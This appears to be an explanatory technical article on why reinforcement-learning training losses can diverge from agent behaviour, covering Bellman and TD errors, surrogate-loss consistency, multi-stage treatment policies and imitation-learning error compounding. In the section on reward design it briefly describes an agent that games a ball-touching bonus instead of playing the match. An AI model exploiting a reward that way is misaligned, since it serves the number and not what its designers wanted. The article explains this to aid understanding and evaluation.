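# When a reinforcement-learning agent's training loss stops tracking its behaviour

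## What do the numbers on a reinforcement-learning training run measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the opening chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto distinguish it by two features, trial-and-error search and delayed reward. Nobody tells the agent the right action, and an action may bring reward only many steps later. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go, Dota and Atari games, to control robots, and to make language models better at mathematics and following instructions.

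Several of the curves from a training run plot a loss, a number that the training algorithm reduces by adjusting the weights of a neural network. A falling loss is a good sign in most of machine learning, but in reinforcement learning the loss is a surrogate loss, which the algorithm minimizes because it cannot directly optimize the reward the agent collects. The reward is itself someone's attempt to express what they want as a number.

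### Returns, policies and values

At each step the agent observes a state $s$, a description of its situation such as the pixels on a screen or the joint angles of a robot. It takes an action $a$. The environment responds with a reward $r$, a single number, and a next state $s'$, which may depend on chance. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy, $\pi$, and a policy can name one action for each state or spread probabilities over several. A run of steps from a starting state to an end is an episode. The return is the total reward the agent collects along the way, usually with later rewards scaled down:

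$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent does slightly better by getting there sooner. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. Since luck affects any single episode, a policy's performance is its expected return, the average over all the episodes it might produce. *Part 1*, the first page of OpenAI's tutorial Spinning Up, notes that engineers often aim for the undiscounted total and apply the discount only when they estimate values. A return curve and a value estimate from the same run can therefore be on different scales.

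A value function gives the expected return from a given point onward. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. $V^\pi(s)$ is the same quantity when $\pi$ also picks the first action. The difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the action's advantage, or how much better it is than the policy's average choice. At least one policy is as good as or better than every other in every state, and the value functions of this optimal policy are written $Q^*$ and $V^*$. An agent that knew $Q^*$ could act optimally without further planning, by taking the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. An agent that does this with an estimate $Q$, which may be wrong, follows the greedy policy of that estimate. Regret is the gap between a policy's expected return and the best achievable.

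Neighbouring values constrain one another. The value of the agent's present position equals the reward it expects now plus the discounted value of wherever it lands. This is the Bellman equation, and it has one version for a given policy and one for the optimal policy:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right], \quad a' \text{ drawn from } \pi$$

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

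The true value function is the only function that satisfies its Bellman equation at every state and action. This makes the equation appealing for training, because an algorithm can test whether an estimate satisfies it without knowing any true value.

### Three errors in a two-state game

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, set out the three errors that recur throughout this subject. For an estimate $Q$ of the values of a policy $\pi$:

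- The value error is $Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$, the distance from the truth.
- The Bellman error is $Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma Q(s',a')]$, the amount by which the estimate violates the Bellman equation.
- The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is $Q(s,a) - (r + \gamma Q(s',a'))$, the same difference computed from a single observed transition.

A small game with invented numbers shows how they differ. It has two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. In A the agent can *stop*, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, or *go*, which gives no reward and leads to B. In B the only action is *draw*, which gives a reward of 20 or 0 with equal probability and ends the episode. Drawing is worth 10 on average, so going is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Stopping is worth only 5, so the optimal policy is to go. The action gap in A is the difference in value between the best and second-best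 actions, which is 4.

Suppose a half-trained agent underrates state B:

| State and action | True value | Estimate | Value error | Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stop | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, go | 9 | 3.6 | −5.4 | 0 |
| B, draw | 10 | 4 | −6 | −6 |

Going has a Bellman error of zero because its estimate, 3.6, is 0.9 times the estimate for B, but both estimates are wrong. The greedy policy compares 5 with 3.6, stops, and collects 5 when it could have collected 9 on average, a regret of 4.

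The TD error at B is 4 − 20 = −16 if the game pays 20 and 4 − 0 = +4 if it pays 0. The average, −6, is the Bellman error. Training algorithms square the TD errors before averaging them, which gives (256 + 16)/2 = 136, whereas the squared Bellman error is 36. The difference of 100 is the variance of the payoff. An agent with the correct estimate of 10 would still have TD errors of −10 and +10, so its average squared TD error would stay at 100 however long it played.

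(Many texts, among them Sutton and Barto's chapter on temporal-difference learning, subtract the other way round and give the TD error the opposite sign. Squaring removes the difference.)

Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the value error often can't be measured, because the true values are unavailable without a full model of the environment, so engineers use other errors instead. An engineer can estimate the value of one state by running the policy from it many times and averaging the returns, but this takes many episodes and the results are noisy. The Bellman error is also hard to compute because it requires an average over everything that could happen next. The TD error is easier because it requires only one transition, and an agent generates millions of these.

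When the environment is fully known and small enough to list in a table, repeatedly replacing every estimate at once with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation leads reliably to the true values. In the two-state game, the first sweep corrects *draw* from 4 to 10 but leaves *go* at 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, because it uses the old estimate for B. The second sweep raises *go* to 9, and the greedy policy switches from stopping to going. The largest value error falls from 6 to 5.4 to 0. *Reinforcement Learning* states that every sweep shrinks the largest value error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. This guarantee does not hold in general for neural networks trained on samples.

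### What three kinds of training run plot

*Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (Geist, Piot and Pietquin, 2016) contrasts two strategies. The first reduces the Bellman error (or residual) of a value function and then acts greedily with respect to that function. The second adjusts the policy to raise its expected return. Q-learning is value-based, policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, and actor-critic methods combine the two approaches.

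In Q-learning the agent acts greedily most of the time, takes an occasional random action to explore, and stores each transition in a memory called a replay buffer. A network $Q_w$ then trains on random batches from the buffer to minimize the squared TD error,

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar w}(s',a') - Q_w(s,a)\right)^2,$$

where $\bar w$ denotes an older, frozen copy of the weights. The deep Q-network, or DQN, which outplayed humans at various Atari games, made this recipe famous. The return of the greedy policy appears nowhere in the formula, and *Reinforcement Learning* lists this among the drawbacks of the approach: the training of $Q$ is "not directly related" to the return the learned policy earns. CleanRL, a library of reference implementations, plots the loss as `td_loss` and, separately, the `episodic_return` of each game.

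Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) alongside a value network (the critic). The critic learns by reducing the value loss, which is its squared error against observed rewards plus estimated future values. The actor uses the critic's estimates to judge its actions. If an agent in the two-state game flips a coin between stopping and going, state A is worth 7 to it, so going has an advantage of +2 and stopping an advantage of −2. The update makes actions with positive advantage more probable and actions with negative advantage less probable. To do this with standard software, engineers define a policy loss, in its simplest form the average of $-\hat A \log \pi(a \mid s)$ over a batch, where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage. They use this loss for its gradient, and its value does not measure performance. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, takes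 several update steps on each batch and clips the objective to discourage large changes in the policy. For a PPO run, CleanRL plots `value_loss`, `policy_loss`, the episodic return, and the entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probabilities.

Policy-gradient training of language models can be described in the same terms. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a full answer is an episode. The reward is typically one score for the whole answer. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes rewards that may come from a verifier that checks correctness or from a preference model. A preference model, also called a reward model, is a network trained to predict human or other judgments. PPO also needs a critic here, which is often as large as the model in training,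 according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all four are right, or all four wrong, the advantages are zero and the group contributes no gradient, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. The main curve is the training reward, the average score that the training grader gives to the model's own attempts.

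Software for training language models also logs other metrics. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the manual page for one open-source implementation, lists a policy loss, a value loss, the mean score from the reward model, and an "RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) reward", which is that score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The drift is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* logs the mean reward, its spread, the entropy, the length of the answers, and the fraction of samples from groups in which every answer scored the same. It logs the KL only if the user turns on the penalty, which is now off by default. For robot-like tasks, RLinf's *Training Metrics*, the equivalent page for another library, recommends the success rate of episodes as the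 most useful signal.

### Moving targets and changing data

A supervised loss, the kind used to train an image classifier, compares predictions with fixed labels on a fixed set of examples. A photograph of a cat keeps its label however the network changes, so the loss measures the same thing throughout training. In reinforcement learning, both the targets and the examples change during training.

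The targets move because the network helps produce them. In the two-state game, the target for *go* is 0.9 times the current estimate for B. While that estimate is 4, the target is 3.6 and the squared error at *go* is zero. Once the agent learns that B is worth 10, the target rises to 9 and the squared error to 29.16, so a loss can rise while the estimates improve. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the network as "chasing its own tail". DQN partly remedies this by computing targets from a frozen copy of the network, which it updates only periodically. A critic's targets also move because it estimates the value of the current policy, which keeps changing.

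Value estimates may never converge when training combines an approximate value function, targets built from that function's own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. This combination is called the deadly triad. The standard example is Baird's counterexample, which has seven states and a reward of zero everywhere. The correct value of every state is zero, and the approximator can represent this exactly, yet TD learning on data from another policy drives the weights to infinity. With a linear approximator like Baird's, TD learning is guaranteed to converge to a good approximation if the data comes from the policy being evaluated.

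The data change because the agent produces them by acting. The half-trained agent in the two-state game chooses to stop, so without exploratory moves it never reaches B, and the transitions it logs show no error. If its policy changes and it goes to B, those transitions enter the data and the average error rises sharply. The early log has poor coverage, the term for how well the data include the states and actions that the policy of interest would visit. Replay buffers soften the effect by mixing in experience from older policies, though the mixture matches no single policy. Policy-gradient methods need fresh data from the current policy. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to the same tutorial, names this dependence of the data on the parameters as a main difference between a policy loss and an ordinary one. Language-model runs often generate text with one piece of software and compute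 gradients with another, and Hugging Face warns that small numerical differences between the two mean that nominally fresh data come from a slightly different policy.

### From the loss to the behaviour people want

Someone who watches a loss fall and infers that the agent is getting better at its job relies on a chain:

training loss → accuracy of value estimates → return of the resulting policy → behaviour people want

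Each link can fail while the others hold. GRPO has no value estimates, so its chain is shorter and runs directly from the policy loss to the return.

Even in the two-state game, a low loss does not guarantee accurate estimates. The greedy agent that always stops has a loss of zero, but two of its three estimates are badly wrong.

An agent with less accurate value estimates can also earn a higher return. Suppose a second agent overrates B and estimates *draw* at 20, *go* at 18 and *stop* at 5. Its errors are +10, +9 and 0, larger than those of the pessimistic agent in the table, yet it chooses *go*, earns 9 on average and has no regret. A greedy policy depends only on which estimate is highest in each state, so large errors do no harm if they preserve the order of the estimates. The pessimistic agent's smaller errors reverse that order and reduce its average return by 4.

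The last link, from return to wanted behaviour, depends on how well the reward was designed. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball. It might learn to ignore the match and keep stepping away from the ball and touching it again. Its value estimates could still be perfect and its return as high as possible. One kind of bonus provably leaves the best policy unchanged. If the designer assigns each state a score $\Phi(s)$ and pays $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ on each move, the bonuses along an episode cancel down to a constant. This doesn't help if the original reward already favours the wrong behaviour. With a language model the problem can be harder to see, because the reward often comes from a reward model that has learned to imitate people's judgments and makes errors of its own. The training curve shows only that reward,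 so checking whether people are getting what they wanted requires a held-out evaluation, which is a test on tasks, and preferably with a grader, that played no part in training.

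## When does minimizing a substitute loss guarantee good decisions?

In classification, too, the loss an algorithm minimizes differs from the result people care about, but statisticians have worked out when minimizing that loss guarantees good decisions. In binary classification, a program takes an input $x$, such as an e-mail, and gives it one of two labels, $+1$ for spam or $-1$ for legitimate mail. It computes a score $f(x)$ and predicts the score's sign. The program makes one decision per message, and that decision doesn't affect which messages arrive later. Much of the guarantee depends on this property, which reinforcement learning lacks.

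### Why classifiers don't minimize their mistakes directly

The target is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct label, so its average is the error rate. Gradient methods can't minimize it because a small change to the weights usually changes no predictions, so the gradient is zero. When a prediction does change, the error rate jumps. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, also point out that for many families of classifiers, finding the classifier with the fewest training errors is computationally intractable.

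Algorithms therefore minimize a surrogate loss that changes gradually with the margin, $m = y f(x)$, where $y$ is the true label. The margin is positive when the prediction is right. Three surrogates are common:

- Hinge loss, $\max(1 - m, 0)$, which support vector machines use.
- Logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, from logistic regression.
- Exponential loss, $e^{-m}$, from the boosting algorithm AdaBoost.

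For a wrong prediction with a margin of −1, the hinge loss is 2 and the logistic loss is 1.31. For a right prediction with a margin of 1, the hinge loss is zero, but the logistic loss is still 0.31. Both losses are convex, meaning their graphs never curve downward. For a linear classifier, any local minimum of a convex loss is therefore also a global minimum, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a worse one.

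### What consistency requires

If 70% of messages of a certain type are spam, the best decision is to call them all spam and be wrong 30% of the time. If the classifier gives this type a score $s$, its average hinge loss is $0.7\max(1-s,0) + 0.3\max(1+s,0)$. This is lowest at $s = 1$, where it equals 0.6. Among scores of zero or below, the lowest loss is 1, at $s = 0$. Minimizing the hinge loss therefore leads to the right label.

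Bartlett and colleagues require the same of every probability of spam $\eta$ other than one half. They call a surrogate $\phi$ classification-calibrated if

$$\min_{s \text{ without the right sign}} \big[\eta\phi(s) + (1-\eta)\phi(-s)\big] \;>\; \min_{s} \big[\eta\phi(s) + (1-\eta)\phi(-s)\big].$$

(Strictly, both minima are infima, since some losses approach their lowest value without reaching it.) The condition concerns one type of message at a time, while consistency concerns the whole stream. Consistency requires that if the expected surrogate loss of a sequence of classifiers approaches its minimum, their error rate also approaches the lowest possible. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the two properties are equivalent for binary classification. Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2022) note in *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*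 that the equivalence extends to any problem with finitely many outcomes. Statisticians also use the name Fisher consistency.

A convex surrogate guarantees good decisions exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at a margin of zero. Hinge, logistic and exponential loss all meet this condition. Bartlett and colleagues give an example that fails although it looks much like the exponential loss. It equals $e^{-2m}$ for margins up to zero and $e^{-m}$ above, so it has a kink at zero. For any message type that is spam between a third and two thirds of the time, a score of exactly zero minimizes this loss. The classifier then labels the message by whatever rule it uses to break ties.

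Consistency also depends on the rule that turns scores into decisions. Finocchiaro and colleagues give the example of hinge loss with a cutoff at 1 instead of 0. The ideal score for the 70% message is exactly 1, which still produces the label "spam". A score of 0.999 has almost the same loss but produces the opposite label. In value-based reinforcement learning, the greedy policy serves as this rule.

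Researchers have sometimes adopted a loss before anyone checked its consistency. Finocchiaro and colleagues report that this happened in top-$k$ classification, where the classifier gets $k$ guesses instead of one, and several surrogates already in use were later found to be inconsistent. With an inconsistent loss, more data and better optimization may bring the classifier closer to the wrong answer.

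### How much regret gets through

Consistency describes the limit, but an engineer always stops short of it. A regret transfer bound covers the case in between. A classifier's target regret is its error rate minus the lowest achievable error rate, and its surrogate regret is its expected surrogate loss minus the lowest achievable surrogate loss. Bartlett and colleagues derived, for every calibrated loss, the tightest bound of the form

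$$\text{target regret} \le \zeta(\text{surrogate regret})$$

that holds for all data distributions. For hinge loss, $\zeta(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon$. Applying their formula to logistic loss gives a bound of at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$.

The difference comes from messages whose two possible labels are almost equally likely. For each message type, the table shows the extra mistakes caused by a wrong label, then the smallest surrogate regret that a wrong label can have.

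| Probability of spam | Extra error rate | Extra hinge loss | Extra logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.082 |
| 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.0098 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The hinge column equals the extra mistakes, while the logistic column shrinks with their square. This is because the average logistic loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a score just on the wrong side of zero adds very little loss. A surrogate regret of 0.01 therefore guarantees a target regret of at most 0.01 with hinge loss, but at most about 0.14 with logistic loss. Guaranteeing a target regret of 0.01 with logistic loss requires reducing the surrogate regret to 0.00005.

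Suppose every message in an inbox is 57% likely to be spam, and a filter gives each a score just below zero. The filter calls every message legitimate and is wrong 57% of the time, whereas calling every message spam would be wrong 43% of the time. Its logistic loss is 0.693, and the best possible loss is 0.683. The loss is therefore only about 1% above its minimum, even though the filter makes the worse decision on every message. An engineer watching the training curve also doesn't know that the minimum is 0.683. The bound applies to regret, but the curve plots loss, and the difference between the two depends on how noisy the labels are.

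This worst case requires many messages with close to even odds. The bound is tighter if few inputs are that ambiguous. This point comes up again later, in the discussion of the action gap.

Hinge loss is one of many surrogates with linear transfer. In *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, Frongillo and Waggoner (2021) proved that every consistent polyhedral surrogate (a convex loss whose graph is made of flat pieces) has a linear transfer, $\zeta(\varepsilon) = C\varepsilon$ for some constant $C$, whenever the target has finitely many possible predictions and labels. They also proved that for smooth surrogates with enough curvature, no bound can shrink faster than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

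Smooth losses can offset hinge loss's advantage because their surrogate regret often falls faster. With $n$ training examples, surrogate regret typically falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a polyhedral loss and can fall like $1/n$ for a smooth one. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples reduce it to 0.01 for the polyhedral loss and 0.0001 for the smooth one. The smooth loss's bound takes the square root of 0.0001, which is 0.01, so the two guarantees are equal. Frongillo and Waggoner also warn that a polyhedral loss may be consistent for a different target from the one its designer intended, in which case the linear bound applies to that other target.

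### Three assumptions behind the guarantee

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues isolates one source of error, the replacement of the 0-1 loss by a surrogate. It leaves out the error from a finite sample and the error from a limited family of classifiers. Its guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- One fixed distribution generates the data, and both regrets refer to it. A filter with a low loss on last year's mail has no guarantee on this year's.
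- The classifier can be any function of the input, so it can give each type of message its own best score.
- Each decision stands alone, and its cost doesn't depend on earlier or later decisions.

The second assumption can fail in a very small example. Suppose nine messages in ten are spam with one link, and the tenth is a newsletter with ten links. The filter's score is $w$ times the number of links, and training can change only $w$. Any positive $w$ labels everything spam and errs on the 10% that are newsletters. Any negative $w$ labels everything legitimate and errs on 90%. The average hinge loss is

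$$0.9\max(1 - w, 0) + 0.1\max(1 + 10w, 0).$$

At $w = 1$ the loss is 1.1. It falls steadily as $w$ decreases, passing 1 at $w = 0$ and reaching its minimum of 0.99 at $w = -0.1$. Gradient descent from $w = 1$ therefore produces a smoothly falling loss curve while the error rate rises from 10% to 90%. This happens because each newsletter has ten links, which makes its loss large when $w$ is positive. Making $w$ negative reduces that loss but misclassifies all the spam. Logistic loss also has its minimum at a negative $w$.

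A richer family of classifiers fixes this problem. If the filter can add a constant to its score, then $(11 - 2x)/9$, where $x$ is the number of links, gives the spam a score of 1 and the newsletters a score of −1, so the hinge loss and the error rate are both zero. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, 2021) stresses that the classical consistency results rely crucially on the assumption that the family contains a best possible classifier. A neural network comes much closer to meeting this assumption than a single weight does, although designers often restrict a policy on purpose so that people can understand it.

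### One decision with a reward

The theory carries over to reinforcement learning most directly when an episode has a single step. In *Efficient Policy Learning from Surrogate-Loss Classification Reductions*, Bennett and Kallus (2020) study how to choose between two treatments, $+1$ and $-1$, using records of past patients. Each record holds the patient's details $x$, the treatment $t$, the outcome $y$, and the probability $e$ that the clinic would give that treatment to a patient with those details. The records don't show what would have happened under the other treatment, so the correct label, meaning the better treatment, is unknown for every patient.

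A reweighting supplies labels. For each record, compute $v = t\,y/e$. On average over patients with the same details, $v$ equals the difference in outcome between the two treatments. A policy that gives treatment $\text{sign}(g(x))$ therefore does well if it makes the average of $v\,\text{sign}(g(x))$ large, and

$$v\,\text{sign}(g(x)) = |v|\,\big(1 - 2\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{sign}(g(x)) \ne \text{sign}(v)]\big).$$

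The bracket contains the 0-1 loss for the label $\text{sign}(v)$, so maximizing the expected outcome is the same as minimizing a weighted error rate. Suppose a clinic chooses between treatments $+1$ and $-1$ by flipping a fair coin. Of two similar patients, one gets $+1$ and has an outcome of 3, and the other gets $-1$ and has an outcome of 1. The first becomes an example with label $+1$ and weight 6, and the second an example with label $-1$ and weight 2. If a classifier must give both patients the same label, $+1$ minimizes the weighted error.

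An algorithm can then replace the weighted 0-1 loss with a weighted logistic loss. Bennett and Kallus proved that a policy that minimizes the expected surrogate loss is optimal if the loss is calibrated and the policy family contains a minimizer of the surrogate over all functions. They also proved a regret transfer bound, which ensures that the policy's regret goes to zero as the surrogate regret does. The records must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If the clinic never gave some patients one of the treatments, $e$ is zero for them and no reweighting can recover the missing outcomes.

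Bennett and Kallus caution that the condition on the policy family may be unreasonable for simple linear policies, for which minimizing the surrogate could lead to systematically wrong decisions. Their experiments also show that when data are limited, regret depends on how a surrogate is used, even if it is consistent. At the ideal policy, the gradient of the logistic loss averages to zero for every kind of patient, not just across all patients. Their method trains a second network to find patients for whom this fails. In simulations with 100 to 10,000 records, it typically had 10% to 20% less regret than ordinary minimization of the average logistic loss, with the clearest absolute gains on small datasets.

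They then used data from a French experiment with two counselling programmes for unemployed people. With neural-network policies, the new method's assignments led to about nine more people in work per thousand than ordinary minimization did, after adjusting for cost (95% interval roughly four to fifteen). Both methods used the same data and surrogate, so choosing a calibrated loss did not by itself determine how good the policy would be.

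### Why convex losses fail over two decisions

Patients with chronic illnesses need a series of treatments, each chosen based on how the earlier ones worked. Statisticians call a rule for making these choices a dynamic treatment regime, which is a policy in reinforcement learning. The reweighting extends to two stages by counting a record toward a policy's value only if both treatments match the ones the policy would have given. The target therefore contains a product of two 0-1 terms, which an algorithm can replace with a surrogate function of two margins to train both decisions at once.

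Laha, Sonabend-W and colleagues (2021), in *Finding the Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes Using Smooth Fisher Consistent Surrogate Loss*, showed that the familiar surrogates then stop working. They maximize instead of minimize, so they write of concave surrogates, which are convex losses turned upside down. Their example has the following total outcomes, where higher is better:

| First treatment | Outcome if the second is +1 | Outcome if the second is −1 | Best follow-up | Geometric mean |
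|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.47 |
| −1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 3.46 |

The best plan is $-1$ and then $+1$, for a total of 6. We now use the exponential loss, $e^{-m_1 - m_2}$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the margins at the two stages, and weight each sequence by its outcome.

1. After a first treatment of $+1$, the second-stage score $s$ contributes $5e^{-s} + 4e^{s}$. The minimum is $2\sqrt{5 \times 4} = 8.94$, at a positive $s$, so the second decision is correct.
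2. After a first treatment of $-1$, the contribution is $6e^{-s} + 2e^{s}$. Its minimum is $2\sqrt{6 \times 2} = 6.93$, again at a positive $s$ and again correct.
3. The first-stage score $s_1$ must then minimize $8.94e^{-s_1} + 6.93e^{s_1}$. The larger coefficient wins, $s_1$ comes out at 0.13, and the policy starts with $+1$.

The learned policy earns 5 when it could have earned 6. Its surrogate regret is zero, so no further training or data would help.

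A good first decision depends on the outcome under the best follow-up, which is why the Bellman equation for optimal values contains a maximum. The exponential loss fails because it uses a geometric mean instead. It undervalues treatment $-1$ because one of that treatment's follow-ups is bad, although the learned policy would never choose that follow-up. The last stage has no later decisions to account for, so the loss works there as it does in ordinary classification.

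Laha and colleagues proved that no surrogate in a broad class of smooth, strictly concave functions is consistent for two stages. The class includes the two-stage versions of exponential and logistic loss. They proved separately that hinge loss, which is not smooth, finds the right first treatment only if that treatment's advantage exceeds a threshold, the sum of the outcomes under the worse follow-ups. In the example the advantage is $6 - 5 = 1$ and the threshold is $4 + 2 = 6$, so the best first-stage score is zero, which favours neither treatment. Adding a constant to every outcome changes no decision but raises the threshold, and the method needs such shifts to make outcomes positive. Zhao and co-workers had proposed this loss in 2015 and claimed that it always recovers the optimal regime. Laha and colleagues suspect, but did not prove, that every concave surrogate fails.

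S-shaped surrogates restore the guarantee. Laha and colleagues multiply two copies of a rising function such as $1 + \tanh(m)$, which levels off at 0 on one side and 2 on the other. After a first treatment of $+1$, the second-stage score now contributes $5(1 + \tanh s) + 4(1 - \tanh s)$, which approaches 10 as $s$ grows. After $-1$, the corresponding limit is 12. These limits are twice the best outcomes, 5 and 6, so maximizing the surrogate ranks the first treatments by their best outcomes, and the policy correctly starts with $-1$. When outcomes are positive, the policy's regret is at most a constant multiple of its surrogate regret, and with $1 + \tanh(m)$ it is never larger than the surrogate regret.

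This approach gives up convexity, so gradient descent can get stuck at a poor solution, even with one decision. Replacing the hinge loss in the newsletter example with $1 - \tanh(m)$ makes the loss lowest for large positive $w$, which is the better choice, but the loss also has a second, shallow minimum near $w = -0.03$. Gradient descent that starts at zero converges to this second minimum, where the error rate is 90%. Laha and colleagues report reliable results in all their simulations, but they acknowledge that guarantees of reaching the global optimum are scarce.

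An algorithm can keep convex losses if it trains one stage at a time, starting from the last. To train an earlier stage, it can only use patients whose later treatments were all optimal. With five stages and two equally likely treatments at each stage, that leaves about one patient in sixteen for the first stage. Q-learning avoids discarding patients by estimating values, but then the policy depends on how accurate those estimates are.

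In *On Fisher Consistency of Surrogate Losses for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Laha, Chapagain and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to any number of stages and treatments per stage, and found that the failure persists. With the multi-treatment exponential loss, the first decision depends on the square of the sum of the square roots of the follow-up values, when it should depend on the largest of those values. They proved inconsistency for a large class of smooth concave surrogates that treat all treatments alike and depend only on differences between scores.

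The 2025 paper also identifies which surrogates succeed within one family, the products of one non-negative loss per stage. Each factor must be consistent for a single decision. Every factor after the first must also satisfy a geometric condition on the values it can take, which rules out many losses that work for one stage. The smooth surrogates that meet these conditions are again non-concave. They stay consistent even within a restricted class of policies, such as linear ones, as long as the class contains the optimal regime. To avoid poor local optima, Laha and colleagues restart training from random points and compute gradients on small random batches. They applied the method to hospital records to choose fluid treatment for patients with severe sepsis.

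### Small errors over many steps

Even a consistent loss can give a weak guarantee when an episode is long. The standard result comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert's actions. The task can be treated as classification, with the situation as input and the expert's action as label, but Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that a low error rate guarantees less here than in ordinary classification. Suppose the agent disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, averaged over the situations the expert encounters, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the agent's expected total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as order $T^2\varepsilon$.

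A car that copies a human driver illustrates the argument. The demonstrations show the road from the middle of the lane. If the car makes a mistake and drifts onto the verge, it sees a view that is absent from its training data, and its low error rate on that data doesn't limit its mistakes there. In the worst case it never recovers and incurs the full cost at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each, and it adds at most $T$ to the total cost.

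With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, a classifier of unrelated images would make 0.1 mistakes on average. The car, if it errs independently at each step and never recovers, would spend an average of 4.9 steps off course. Over 200 steps, the classifier's average doubles to 0.2, while the car's rises almost fourfold, to 18.8. This is a worst case, and an agent that gets back on course within a few steps does much better. An agent that imitated the expert perfectly would still do as well as the expert, so the loss is consistent. The weakness is in the transfer bound, because the algorithm measures the error in the situations the expert reaches, not in those the agent will face. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon later proposed DAgger, which lets the agent drive, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and adds the answers to the training data.

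### Which assumptions reinforcement learning breaks

An agent that learns by minimizing TD error violates the assumption of a fixed data distribution, because its policy determines which states enter the data and that policy changes during training. Training on a fixed log of old data avoids this shift, but the log may have poor coverage of the states a better policy would visit.

The assumption of isolated decisions also fails, because an action changes which states come next, and an error can therefore lose far more than one step's reward. The failure that Laha and colleagues found does not apply directly to Q-learning, because the Q-learning target explicitly contains the maximum. But that maximum is taken over estimated values, so overestimating a single action is enough to distort it.

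A rich family of functions is easier to obtain because modern networks are large, but Baird's counterexample showed that having one does not ensure that TD learning converges.

TD learning also differs from classification in a way the three assumptions don't cover. Surrogate regret measures how far the loss is above a fixed minimum, but the minimum of a TD loss changes as its targets change.

Some parts of modern training are closer to the classical case. A reward model learns from a fixed set of human judgments, though a policy may later produce answers unlike any in that set. When a language model gets one score per answer, its training resembles a one-step problem if the whole answer counts as a single action, and its prompts can come from a fixed distribution. But the answers it trains on still change with its policy.

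## Does a small Bellman error mean the value estimates are accurate?

Policy evaluation means estimating the values of one fixed policy. It is the simplest setting in which to compare Bellman error with value error, because the true values don't change as the algorithm learns. An estimate with zero Bellman error at every state and action is exactly right. Trained neural networks rarely achieve this, so an engineer needs to know how wrong an estimate can be when its Bellman error is small, or when it is zero on only part of the environment.

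### Why errors cancel

Write $\Delta(s,a)$ for the value error and $\epsilon(s,a)$ for the Bellman error. Substituting $Q = Q^\pi + \Delta$ into the definition of the Bellman error gives

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \Delta(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma Q^\pi(s',a')\right] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right].$$

The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so the first and third terms cancel, which leaves

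$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right].$$

The Bellman error in a state is therefore the value error there minus the discounted average value error one step later. If these two terms have the same sign, they partly or completely cancel. For the half-trained agent in the two-state game, they cancelled completely at *go*, because the value error there, −5.4, was 0.9 times the value error of −6 at *draw*. If the estimate for *draw* had been 6 too high instead, the value errors would have been the same size, but the Bellman error at *go* would have been −10.8.

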